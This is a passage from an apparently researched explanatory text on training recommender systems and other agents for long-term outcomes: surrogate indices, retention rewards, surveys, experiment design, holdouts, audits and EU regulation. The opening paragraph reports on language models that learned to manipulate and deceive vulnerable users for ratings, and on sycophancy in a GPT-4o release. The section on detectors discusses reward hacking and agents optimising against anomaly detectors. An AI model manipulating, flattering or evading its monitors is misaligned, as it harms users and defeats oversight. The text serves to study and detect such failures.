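Chat assistants can face the same incentive when they learn from users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A milder failure reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had added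 a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI released it because it did well in A/B tests. The episode shows that training on approval can produce flattery in a deployed product, but it is weaker evidence of user tampering, because the ratings could have rewarded flattery that people already liked.

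## Training recommenders on long-term outcomes

Thumbs-up ratings, like clicks, arrive within seconds, before users have had time to regret their choice. Several platforms have therefore tried to train on later outcomes, mainly whether users come back and whether they say they are satisfied. If disappointed users stay away, training on return visits rewards clickbait less. But later outcomes are much harder to learn from, and return visits are still only a proxy for what the service is worth to users.

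### Why return visits are hard to learn from

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the difficulties of training a recommender on user retention at Kuaishou. Whether someone returns depends on many things outside the app, such as the day of the week or the news. Very active users return often whatever they see, so their visits can dominate training. Users also return hours or days after the recommendations, which makes training unstable because the policy has changed in the meantime.

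The effect of a single recommendation is also tiny. If a poor video lowers the viewer's chance of returning the next day from 60 per cent to 59.9 per cent, an experiment would need nearly four million viewers in each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards, and a recommender has to compare millions of videos. Detecting a difference in click rates between two videos, one at 20 per cent and the other at 8 per cent, would take only about 130 viewers in each group.

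Data on satisfaction and trust are even scarcer, because they have to be collected by asking users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. Participants agreed that most ranking changes move users' overall satisfaction too little to measure reliably. Facebook asked users whether they thought the company cared about them, and the answers seldom changed significantly even after large product changes.

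Longer experiments capture more of a ranking change's long-term effect, but companies rarely run them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect builds up smoothly, a two-week test would capture less than a third of it.

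### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Medical researchers often judge a cancer treatment by whether tumours shrink, because it takes years to find out how long patients live. Tumour size is a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used to predict a late one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction.

Their method needs two sets of data. The first consists of records of past users, with their early behaviour, their background and the late outcome. These records supply the index:

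index(s, x) = average late outcome among past users with early behaviour s and background x

The second comes from an experiment that ends before the late outcome arrives. The estimated long-term effect is

(average index in the treatment group) − (average index in the control group)

Suppose that, in past records, each extra save per week goes with two more active days over the next six months, and each extra long watch per week goes with 0.1 more active days. If a new ranking raises saves by 0.05 per week and long watches by 0.5 per week, the index predicts 0.05 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 more active days per user over six months.

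The estimate is correct under three conditions. First, the two groups in the experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, early behaviour must predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the past records. Third, the change being tested must affect the late outcome only through early behaviour, so that among users with the same early behaviour and background, the late outcome is statistically independent of which group they were in. Statisticians call the third condition surrogacy.

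Surrogacy is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the new ranking also favours videos that start with loud music, which annoys people without changing how much they save or watch in the first week, and this reduces their active days by 0.3 over six months. The true effect is then a loss of 0.15 days, while the effect estimated from the index is still a gain of 0.15. Analysts cannot detect the mistake from the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

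Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They hid the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them from the first six quarters of data, using records from three other sites to build the index. The prediction was close to the effect measured over nine years, and its standard error was 35 per cent smaller. They accept that surrogacy is open to doubt in any single application, and propose a library of indices that have predicted the right effect in several studies.

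Businesses have also used an index to choose which customers to target. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy trained on customers' revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. An index for 18-month revenue estimated effects better. After the first month, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the study had little statistical power to compare policies trained on the index with policies trained on the true outcome, so it could have missed a sizeable difference.

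*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that applying surrogates to a large recommender at Google improved long-term user experience in several live experiments. The team used "long-term user experience" to mean users returning to the platform, and noted that researchers were still working out how to define a good experience.

### How surrogates fail on platforms

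An average can mislead even when early behaviour does cause the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a subscription service where this happens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine in ten subscribers are loyal and will stay anyway, and a new ranking gets them to watch an hour more per week. The tenth is unsure about staying, watches half an hour less and becomes 5 percentage points more likely to cancel. Average viewing rises by 51 minutes a week, so an index that does not distinguish the two groups would show an improvement, even though cancellations rise by half a percentage point.

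Most of the experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that effects seldom change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same metric. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision to launch a change would have been the same at two weeks as at two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that a company gains more from running many short tests than it loses in reliability.

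However, two months is still a short time, and the workshop named three kinds of change where reversals are more common: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. Bait belongs to the first kind. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so a 5 per cent error rate would mean at least 500 wrong decisions a year. Many would be close calls of little importance, but errors that all favour bait would add up.

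Optimising a surrogate can also destroy the correlation that justified using it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, after which a team raises day-7 activity by sending notifications every seven days. The surrogate improves, but the past data provide no evidence that users who return because of a notification will still be active on day 60. An agent trained on the surrogate could learn the same tactic.

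A permanent change to a ranking violates surrogacy almost by definition, because it keeps affecting users after the test ends, and measurements from the first week can't capture an effect that starts in the tenth. Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend checking surrogates against at least a few long experiments. They also prefer to learn surrogates from experiments rather than from ordinary records, because in ordinary records people with more free time both use an app more today and return more often next month. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, estimates from ordinary records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. But learning a surrogate purely from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as the surrogate has components, and few companies have enough.

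### Rewarding the return itself

Cai and colleagues trained an agent at Kuaishou directly on how soon users came back, rather than on a surrogate. Existing networks predict eight kinds of reaction to each candidate video, such as watch time, likes and follows. At each request, the agent chooses eight weights for combining these predictions into a score, and the user gets the six videos with the highest scores.

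When the user closes the app, a clock starts, and it stops when the user opens the app again. The agent tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ was 0.95, but it applies only between sessions. If it applied at every request, a return after a session of 50 requests would count for only 8 per cent of its value at the first request, and the agent would hardly learn from it.

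To reduce noise, Cai and colleagues divided the actual time until a user returned by the time that another network had predicted, so a user who always stays away for two days is not counted as a failure. They trained separate policies for more and less active users. They also gave less weight to data that the current policy would be much more likely to produce than the older policy that produced it. Because a reward that arrives only at the end of a session is hard to learn from, they added a second objective, the sum of watch time and interactions, and gave it the same weight as return time in the training formula.

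In a live test, Cai and colleagues compared the agent with a standard search method for tuning ranking weights. After 100 days, users in the agent's group opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2 per cent higher. Next-day retention was up by 0.053 per cent and one-week retention by 0.063 per cent. The changes are small, but the researchers say 0.01 per cent is statistically significant on such a platform. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply, so a two-week test would have missed most of them.

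The test shows that training on return visits is feasible, but it does not isolate the effect of the return-time reward, because the agent also had a direct incentive to raise watch time and the baseline used a different learning method. In a simulation that allowed a cleaner comparison, users returned after an average of 2.00 days when the agent counted only the next gap between visits, and 1.96 days when it also counted later gaps.

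Ben Ayed and colleagues chose an intermediate horizon, the whole session. In their live test on 40 million users, the reward was the predicted probability that the user would save a video. The agent's policy increased saves by 3.7 per cent, videos watched by 8.9 per cent and sessions with at least ten interactions by 4.7 per cent. Videos watched for more than ten seconds, which were not part of the reward, rose four times as much as saves.

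Their discount factor of 0.75 per video made the horizon shorter than the word "session" suggests, because a save ten videos later counts for less than 6 per cent of an immediate one. They did not measure whether users came back on later days, so the results support a claim about longer sessions but not about long-term value. In the simulation, users also hid 2.5 per cent fewer videos. This would be better evidence of satisfaction than longer viewing, but the live results do not include hides.

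### Adding downstream rewards to an ordinary ranker

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Pinterest has deployed as a less resource-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning. Pinterest users browse images, called pins, and save the ones they like. The company keeps its ordinary ranker but also trains it on downstream rewards, the team's term for what users do later, mostly in the same session.

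To choose the rewards, the team looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting rise in use. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks and recorded what these users did on one day. They then checked which users were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and about 4 per cent were. Given one user who became a regular in this sense and one who did not, a model using only that day's behaviour could identify the future regular 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

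The results depended on how the team counted. When they compared a user's clicks with the same user's past totals, more clicks went with more use later. When they compared clicks per pin shown, more clicks went with less. Light browsing across many topics changed sign in the same way. Saves and longer exploration of related pins went with more use later by either method, so the team built its main reward on deeper engagement of this kind:

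R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the user's first action after the recommendation, r₂ is the value of the second, and so on. Saves, downloads and screenshots have positive values, and opening a pin has a value of zero.

A second reward deducts points each time a user opens a pin, leaves within about a second and does nothing of value afterwards, which often means the pin was not what it appeared to be. The third, for "use case adoption", gives one point when a user engages with a pin unlike any of their established interests.

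For the first two rewards, the ranker predicts the reward for each candidate and adds the weighted prediction to the candidate's score. The team set the weights so that immediate engagement stayed about level while return visits rose. For the third, they doubled the weight of the relevant examples in training. The table shows results for frequent ("core") and less frequent users from live tests on the home page, each lasting about a month.

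| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, others | Time spent, core users | Time spent, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for quickly abandoned pins | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

A session counts as successful if it includes at least one save, search, click or similar action. Opening a single pin is enough, so a successful session is weak evidence that people found what they wanted. The reward for deeper sessions also raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent, and the same reward in notifications raised it by 0.11 per cent. With the penalty, users hid and reported fewer pins, which is the clearest sign in these tests that users benefited.

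The first version of the penalty used a one-second threshold for everyone. Results for the home page as a whole improved, but longer measurement showed that less frequent users were using Pinterest less and returning less often. The home page was also drawing engagement away from other parts of the app. The team fixed both problems by lowering the threshold to half a second for less frequent users and retuning the weights. As in the traffic cases, the failure was one of scope. The early result covered too short a time and only one page of the app, and averaging across all users hid the decline among less frequent users.

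Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to deeper actions leading to longer sessions, which lead to quicker returns and, in turn, to retention. Users whose sessions lasted more than five minutes returned about two hours sooner, at the median, than those with shorter sessions. But someone with a free evening will save more items, stay longer and come back sooner without any of these causing the others. The live tests are better evidence because users were assigned at random, although the tests lasted a month, and such effects on social media take about that long to reach half their full size.

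### Surveys, controls and quality ratings

All the methods so far infer value from behaviour, but platforms can also ask users directly. They ask a small random sample of users about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a network to predict how everyone else would answer. The ranker then adds the predicted answer to its score. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used surveys this way.

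These predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relationship is linear, posts predicted to score two standard deviations above average on satisfaction will average only 0.4 standard deviations above it when users answer. Weak predictions can still have an effect over millions of recommendations. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

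Survey results depend heavily on wording. People answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Most give four or five points out of five, so one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try different wordings until the answers support what it already wanted to do. Former Facebook employees claim that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

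Explicit controls, such as a button to see less of something, express a user's wishes more directly, but on most platforms only a few per cent of people use them. People who don't use a control may still want what it offers. According to a Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, but 35 per cent left it hidden when that was the default.

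Rare signals can still be informative. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the small cross that lets users dismiss a post, and used its predictions to rank posts for everyone. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent. However, organised groups can report or dismiss posts to suppress their opponents, so some platforms limit how much any user's reports count.

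Quality ratings come from paid raters, or a classifier trained on their judgements, who score an item for qualities such as how informative it is or whether it is clickbait, regardless of who is viewing it. Many workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement were negatively correlated, especially for political and health content. Facebook and others have also found that posts that appeal to people with different politics tend to be higher quality, so the range of people who engage with a post can serve as a cheap quality signal.

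There is fairly good evidence that quality ratings increase engagement in the long run. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but was higher than a comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed several quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but there was no clear public evidence of this.

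### People also return out of habit

Retention is a better proxy than clicks because it reflects disappointment that builds up slowly. But it does not distinguish users who return because their last visit was worthwhile from those who return out of habit or compulsion. Kuaishou's return-time reward, for example, favours shorter gaps between sessions, so a user who anxiously checks an app every half hour counts as a greater success than one who enjoys it for an hour every evening and returns about 23 hours later.

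Retention can also stay level while users get steadily less out of a service. In the earlier example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user kept the app until the net benefit turned negative. Training on retention would penalise a recommender for pushing the net benefit below zero, but not for reducing it to just above zero.

A surrogate has this same problem if the outcome it predicts does. Validation can show that saves in the first week predict return visits in the sixth month, but not that those visits benefited users. Pinterest's rewards are somewhat less prone to the problem because saving or downloading an image is more deliberate than letting the next video play. Of these methods, only surveys could reveal that users regret a habit, but platforms mostly judge surveys by whether using them raises retention.

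### A longer horizon and the incentive to influence

A longer horizon removes the advantage of bait, but it can also reward an agent for changing users' tastes. In the earlier examples, an agent gave up bait when its weekly discount factor was above about 0.94, and switched a user from gardening to gossip when its discount factor per step was above two-thirds. If those steps were a week apart, any agent with a discount factor high enough to give up bait would also change the user's tastes. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general, because a discount factor weights a reward by when it arrives, regardless of how the agent obtained it.

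The methods differ in how much scope they give an agent to influence users. Kuaishou's agent plans over many sessions and could in principle gain by strengthening users' habits, although it can adjust only eight weights. A ranker that optimises only for the current session has less to gain from shaping tastes that take weeks to form. Pinterest's reward for new interests openly encourages such influence. It raised the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of content by 0.18 per cent. Users may welcome the new interests, but the team's stated reason for the reward is that users with more interests are more likely to stay.

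Quality ratings can help a ranker avoid bait without planning ahead or having an incentive to influence users later, because they penalise bait as soon as it appears. Someone still has to decide what counts as quality, and highly rated items may change people's tastes anyway.

### Who defines the outcome

In nearly all these systems the company defines the long-term outcome, usually as continued use or revenue. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) are unusually explicit about this in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*. They sort their metrics into user satisfaction, benefits to authors and platform profits. User satisfaction consists of session length, watch time and click rate, while weekly retention is listed under platform profits.

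Another Kuaishou agent learns which recommendations will strengthen the relationship between a viewer and a creator over months. The relationship progresses from clicks to longer views, then follows, and finally virtual gifts, which bring in revenue. In a 2024 test on live streams, revenue rose by 38.6 per cent, with an error range of 13 to 60 per cent, while the number of people who sent gifts in a given week rose by only 5.4 per cent. If gifts account for most of the revenue, the average giver spent about a third more. Creators gained 8 per cent more new followers. The company defines these gains as long-term value, but the test did not measure whether givers were glad to have spent the money.

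The sacrifice a platform makes depends on the outcome it chooses. YouTube lost watch time only temporarily and came out ahead. Long experiments are a greater burden, because they tie up engineers and keep some users on an inferior version for months. Protecting users' tastes may require an even larger sacrifice. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalty for shifting preferences cut engagement by 30 per cent, with no later recovery.

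A company willing to accept a permanent loss for its users' sake would still need to know whether they were better off. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with the old one, which it had kept for some users for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation over one to six months, so a company could easily miss a real improvement or harm.

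## Detecting harm that the optimised metric does not show

An agent's behaviour may reveal a harm that surveys are too insensitive to detect. Before deployment, engineers can compare a new agent's actions with those of a policy they already trust. After deployment, they need experiments and measurements that cover the people and places the agent's reward leaves out.

### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

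Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test this kind of comparison. A detector receives a set of unfamiliar policies and one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal. It must give each unfamiliar policy an anomaly score without access to the true reward.

The unfamiliar policies came from the experiments on network size, in the two traffic simulations and the pandemic one. Pan and colleagues ran each traffic policy five times to estimate its true reward. One of the researchers then labelled each traffic policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies. They left out the ambiguous policies, which makes the benchmark easier than real use, where nobody removes the borderline cases.

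In traffic, their detectors run the unfamiliar policy and stop every ten steps to compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the current situation. One measure of the difference is

H = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities that the unfamiliar policy and the trusted policy give to an action, and the sum covers all possible actions. H is 0 when the probabilities match and 1 when the policies have no action in common. For example, suppose the trusted policy accelerates 90 per cent of the time and otherwise brakes. A policy that does each half the time differs from it by 0.11, and one that brakes 90 per cent of the time differs by 0.4.

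Pan and colleagues call this the Hellinger distance, and they also tried a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A policy's anomaly score is either the mean distance over the run or the range, the largest distance minus the smallest.

The main measure of the detectors' performance was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a perfect detector gives 100.

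| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

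The blocked on-ramp, in the third row, was among the hardest failures to detect. Pairing each of the 7 problematic policies with each of the 16 acceptable ones gives 112 pairs. The mean Jensen–Shannon detector ranked 59 pairs correctly, compared with an average of 56 for guessing. The range detector ranked 80 correctly, but random scores would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so 23 policies are too few to establish that it works.

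Pan and colleagues also report each detector's F-1 score, which is high when a detector catches most of the problematic policies and raises few false alarms. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, but a detector that flagged all ten policies would get the same score, because seven of them were problematic. The other tasks are even smaller.

Every detector fell below 60 per cent AUROC on at least one task. On the pandemic task, one of the mean detectors did worse than guessing, while the range detector had one of its best results. An engineer with a new task would not know in advance which detector to use.

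### Why harmful actions can look ordinary

These detectors compare actions one moment at a time, but the harm on the ramp builds up over the whole run. Suppose the trusted policy accelerates a car up the ramp at an average of 0.5 metres per second squared, while a hacking policy's average acceleration is zero. If both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, H is only 0.03 at each step. After 20 seconds, though, the trusted policy's car is travelling at about 10 metres per second, while the hacking policy's car is still crawling.

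A third policy, whose accelerations average 1.5, would get the car up to speed sooner. Its distance from the trusted policy is 0.12, so its anomaly score would be almost four times that of the policy that blocks the ramp. The score measures how unusual a policy is, and an unusual policy may be better than the trusted one.

The range detector may have done better on the ramp because it reacts to brief, sharp departures, such as a car driving normally and then braking at the merge, which a mean over the whole run dilutes. Comparing occupancy measures would address the problem more directly, since a car that spends the whole run on the ramp visits very different situations from one that merges.

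If the training reward penalises high anomaly scores from a detector, the agent will learn to lower its score, possibly by finding harmful behaviour that the detector misses. Pan and colleagues therefore say that such detectors must withstand an agent optimising against them.

More recent detectors also have limitations. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes several of these detectors. One compares the proxy reward with performance on the true objective, so it is of little use when nobody can measure the true objective. Another checks the reward itself for unusual patterns, using ten statistics such as variance, trend and the number of sudden jumps. It could detect the jump in average speed when cars start parking on the ramp, but a jump can also mean that the agent has learned to drive well. Its alarm threshold is the 90th percentile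 of scores in the training data, so about a tenth of those data would trigger it.

*RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets to test how well language models recognise reward hacking without extra training. Such a monitor needs text to read, such as another model's code or reasoning. A signal policy produces only a sequence of green lights, so a monitor would have to judge it by the resulting traffic. Liu, Sun and Zheng's worst-case reward weights can also help diagnose a policy by indicating which goals would suffer most under it.

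### Tests that harm their own control group

A policy that passes these checks still has to work on real streets. Installing it at some junctions and comparing them with the rest gives misleading results if the treated junctions affect the untreated ones, an effect statisticians call interference.

Suppose the average delay is 60 seconds at every junction along a road, and engineers install a new policy at every second one. Delay falls to 54 seconds at those junctions, but the cars they release pile up at the untreated junctions in between, where delay rises to 68 seconds. A test that compares the two groups would show a gain of 14 seconds, although the average delay over all junctions has risen to 61 seconds. If the city then installs the policy everywhere and the two effects add up, each junction's own signal cuts its delay by 6 seconds while its neighbours' signals add 8, so the average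 delay rises to 62 seconds.

The test reports a larger gain when delay rises at the untreated neighbouring junctions. If their delay had risen to 80 seconds, the reported gain would have been 26 seconds. An easy precaution is to compare these junctions with their own past, which would show the rise from 60 to 68 seconds, although roadworks or bad weather could cause a similar rise.

Online platforms have the same problem when users compete for something scarce. If a ride-hailing company offers half its riders lower fares, they book more cars and leave fewer for the other half. By comparing the two halves, the company would overestimate how many extra trips it would gain from lowering everyone's fares.

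### Randomising whole districts

If a city assigns whole districts to the new policy or the old one, most neighbouring junctions are in the same group, and interference remains only near the boundaries.

In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, David Holtz and colleagues describe an Airbnb experiment that measured how much interference between listings distorts test results. The company tested a fee increase in two ways, by randomly assigning individual listings and by randomly assigning clusters of similar listings. At least 20 per cent of the effect estimated from individual listings was due to interference. One likely reason is that guests who avoided a more expensive listing booked a similar one in the control group.

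The cost is a less precise result, because junctions in the same district tend to have good and bad days together. If each district has m junctions and the correlation between their delays is ρ, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten junctions per district and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 200 junctions give only as much information as 54 independent ones. Larger districts have fewer junctions near a boundary, but they increase the factor and leave fewer districts to compare.

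### Switching the whole system on and off

A city can also compare two policies by applying each one everywhere in turn. Minnesota did this in 2000 after drivers complained about long waits at ramp meters, the signals that control the rate at which cars enter a highway. The state turned off about 430 meters around Minneapolis and St Paul for several weeks. According to Cambridge Systematics, the consultants who evaluated the trial, traffic volume on the highways fell by 9 per cent and crashes rose by 26 per cent. Drivers also lost more time on the slower highways than they saved on the ramps.

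The meters had therefore benefited the network as a whole, even though the waits that drivers complained about were real. When the state turned the meters back on, it limited waits on most ramps to four minutes.

If a test switches from the old policy to the new one only once, a change in the season or the weather can distort the result. A switchback experiment reduces this risk by alternating between the two policies many times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a pricing algorithm by treating a large city as a single unit. At any moment, all riders get prices from the same algorithm, so no control group competes with them for cars.

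The main difficulty is carryover, when the effects of one period continue into the next. If a signal policy leaves long queues at ten o'clock, its replacement starts with those queues, and engineers may wrongly attribute them to the new policy. They can discard the data recorded just after each switch, but if periods last an hour and carryover lasts 20 minutes, they lose a third of their observations. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists three other sources of error: regular daily or weekly patterns, correlation between outcomes over time, and other experiments running at once.

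Switchbacks also need a long time to detect small effects. Ride-sharing experiments seldom last more than two weeks and typically have effects of 0.5 to 2 per cent, according to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024). Suppose a city's average delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. If the city alternates two signal policies daily for two weeks, it can reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 per cent or more. Detecting a difference of 1 per cent would take more than nine months.

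Switching more often allows more comparisons but also increases carryover. The best interval therefore depends on how long the effects last and how similar conditions are from one period to the next.

A switchback experiment, which alternates between policies over time, cannot accurately measure changes that are slow to appear or do not reverse. Drivers may take weeks to find new routes, so an experiment that switches policies every day would miss their response. In the experiment on X, switching off the algorithm did not undo the shift in opinions that switching it on had caused. If the researchers had alternated the two feeds for each user, the shift would have carried over into the periods without the algorithm, making the difference between the feeds look smaller than it was.

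### Holdout groups

Detecting slow effects on users requires a different design, in which a platform keeps a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for months or years. Facebook ran a similar test for two years, except that the small group got the changed version, a ranking without quality measures.

The advertising experiment at Pandora shows how much a short test can miss. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov describe it in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018). Pandora divided almost 35 million listeners into groups that heard different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a one-month experiment would have suggested. Google's ads study had found a similar delay in users' reactions.

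Few companies can divide that many users among long-term groups. They usually keep holdouts small, because the people in them miss every improvement. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 60 per cent return the next day. A holdout of 1 per cent could reliably detect a change in that rate as small as about 0.4 percentage points, while an even split of all users could detect one of about 0.09 points.

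The comparison also has to include people who leave. If a ranking drives away its most dissatisfied users, average satisfaction among those who remain may go up. SUMO's trip statistics can be skewed in the same way when they leave out cars that never arrive.

A holdout is still subject to interference because its members see videos from creators who have adapted to the new ranking. A decline in video quality therefore affects both the holdout and the users who get the new ranking, so comparing the two groups reveals little of it.

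### Measurements to keep outside the reward

Experiments end, but traffic and users keep changing, so operators also need to monitor outcomes that the agent is not trained on.

| What to monitor | Harm it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed across the network | Cars leaving one junction only to join a jam | Demand also varies with holidays and weather |
| Longest waits | A side street that never gets a green | A faulty detector can report an endless wait |
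| Complaints | Noise and danger on a residential street | The number depends on how easy it is to complain |
| Return visits | Disappointment that builds up slowly | Habit and compulsion also bring people back |

In the earlier spillback example, throughput at junction A rose at first, but the number of completed trips did not. Counting the cars that enter and leave the whole network would reveal this, and the difference between the two counts is the number of cars still inside.

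A few long waits barely change the average. If one driver in a hundred waits 20 minutes longer, the average rises by only 12 seconds. The operator also has to count drivers who are still waiting, because a system that records a wait only when the light turns green misses the waits that haven't ended, including the worst ones.

Complaints can reveal harm to people whom the reward does not cover, such as residents of a street that a navigation app has filled with cars. But the number of complaints depends partly on how easy they are to make. Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union (EU) have needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. In November 2026, Meta, which owns both platforms, accepted a binding commitment to reduce this to two within four months. Any later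 rise in reports may be due entirely to the easier form.

Return visits are most informative when the operator counts them separately for different groups of users, because an overall figure can hide a decline in one group, like the one among Pinterest's less frequent users.

These measurements work as an independent check only as long as engineers keep them out of the reward.

### Audits by outsiders

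A company has little incentive to look for harm that its revenue depends on. Outside researchers can look for it by creating accounts that follow a script and recording what the recommender shows each account. They control everything such an account does, so they can change one habit at a time, such as how long it lingers on videos about dieting. But platforms may detect scripted accounts and treat them differently. As with the bots in the earlier YouTube audit, researchers also cannot use these accounts to learn whether a recommender changes people.

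Real users can also donate their data, as people did for the Twitter audit. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation reported on more than 20,000 YouTube users who installed its browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a video and randomly varied what feedback, if any, YouTube received when a user pressed it. Compared with no feedback, a "not interested" signal prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, while asking YouTube not to recommend the channel prevented 43 per cent.

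People who install such an extension may be unusually dissatisfied with YouTube, so we can't infer much from the study about how many bad recommendations the typical user gets. The random assignment still makes it good evidence that one of the platform's main controls had little effect.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of these checks compulsory for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks from their design and algorithms. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). They must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to internal data for studying such risks.

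The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has come into conflict with platforms over access to data. In October 2025, it issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to TikTok's public data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Two months later, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic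 Risk*, 2026).

Kuaishou's return-time reward encourages frequent opening of the app, so the company's engineers could see a rise in visits as a success while a regulator could see it as a warning. To tell which it is, an auditor would need more detail, such as the time of day, the length of each visit and whether users had tried to cut down.

The European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta in July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that Meta disregarded available information about minors' use at night, and that users can easily dismiss its time-management tools. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

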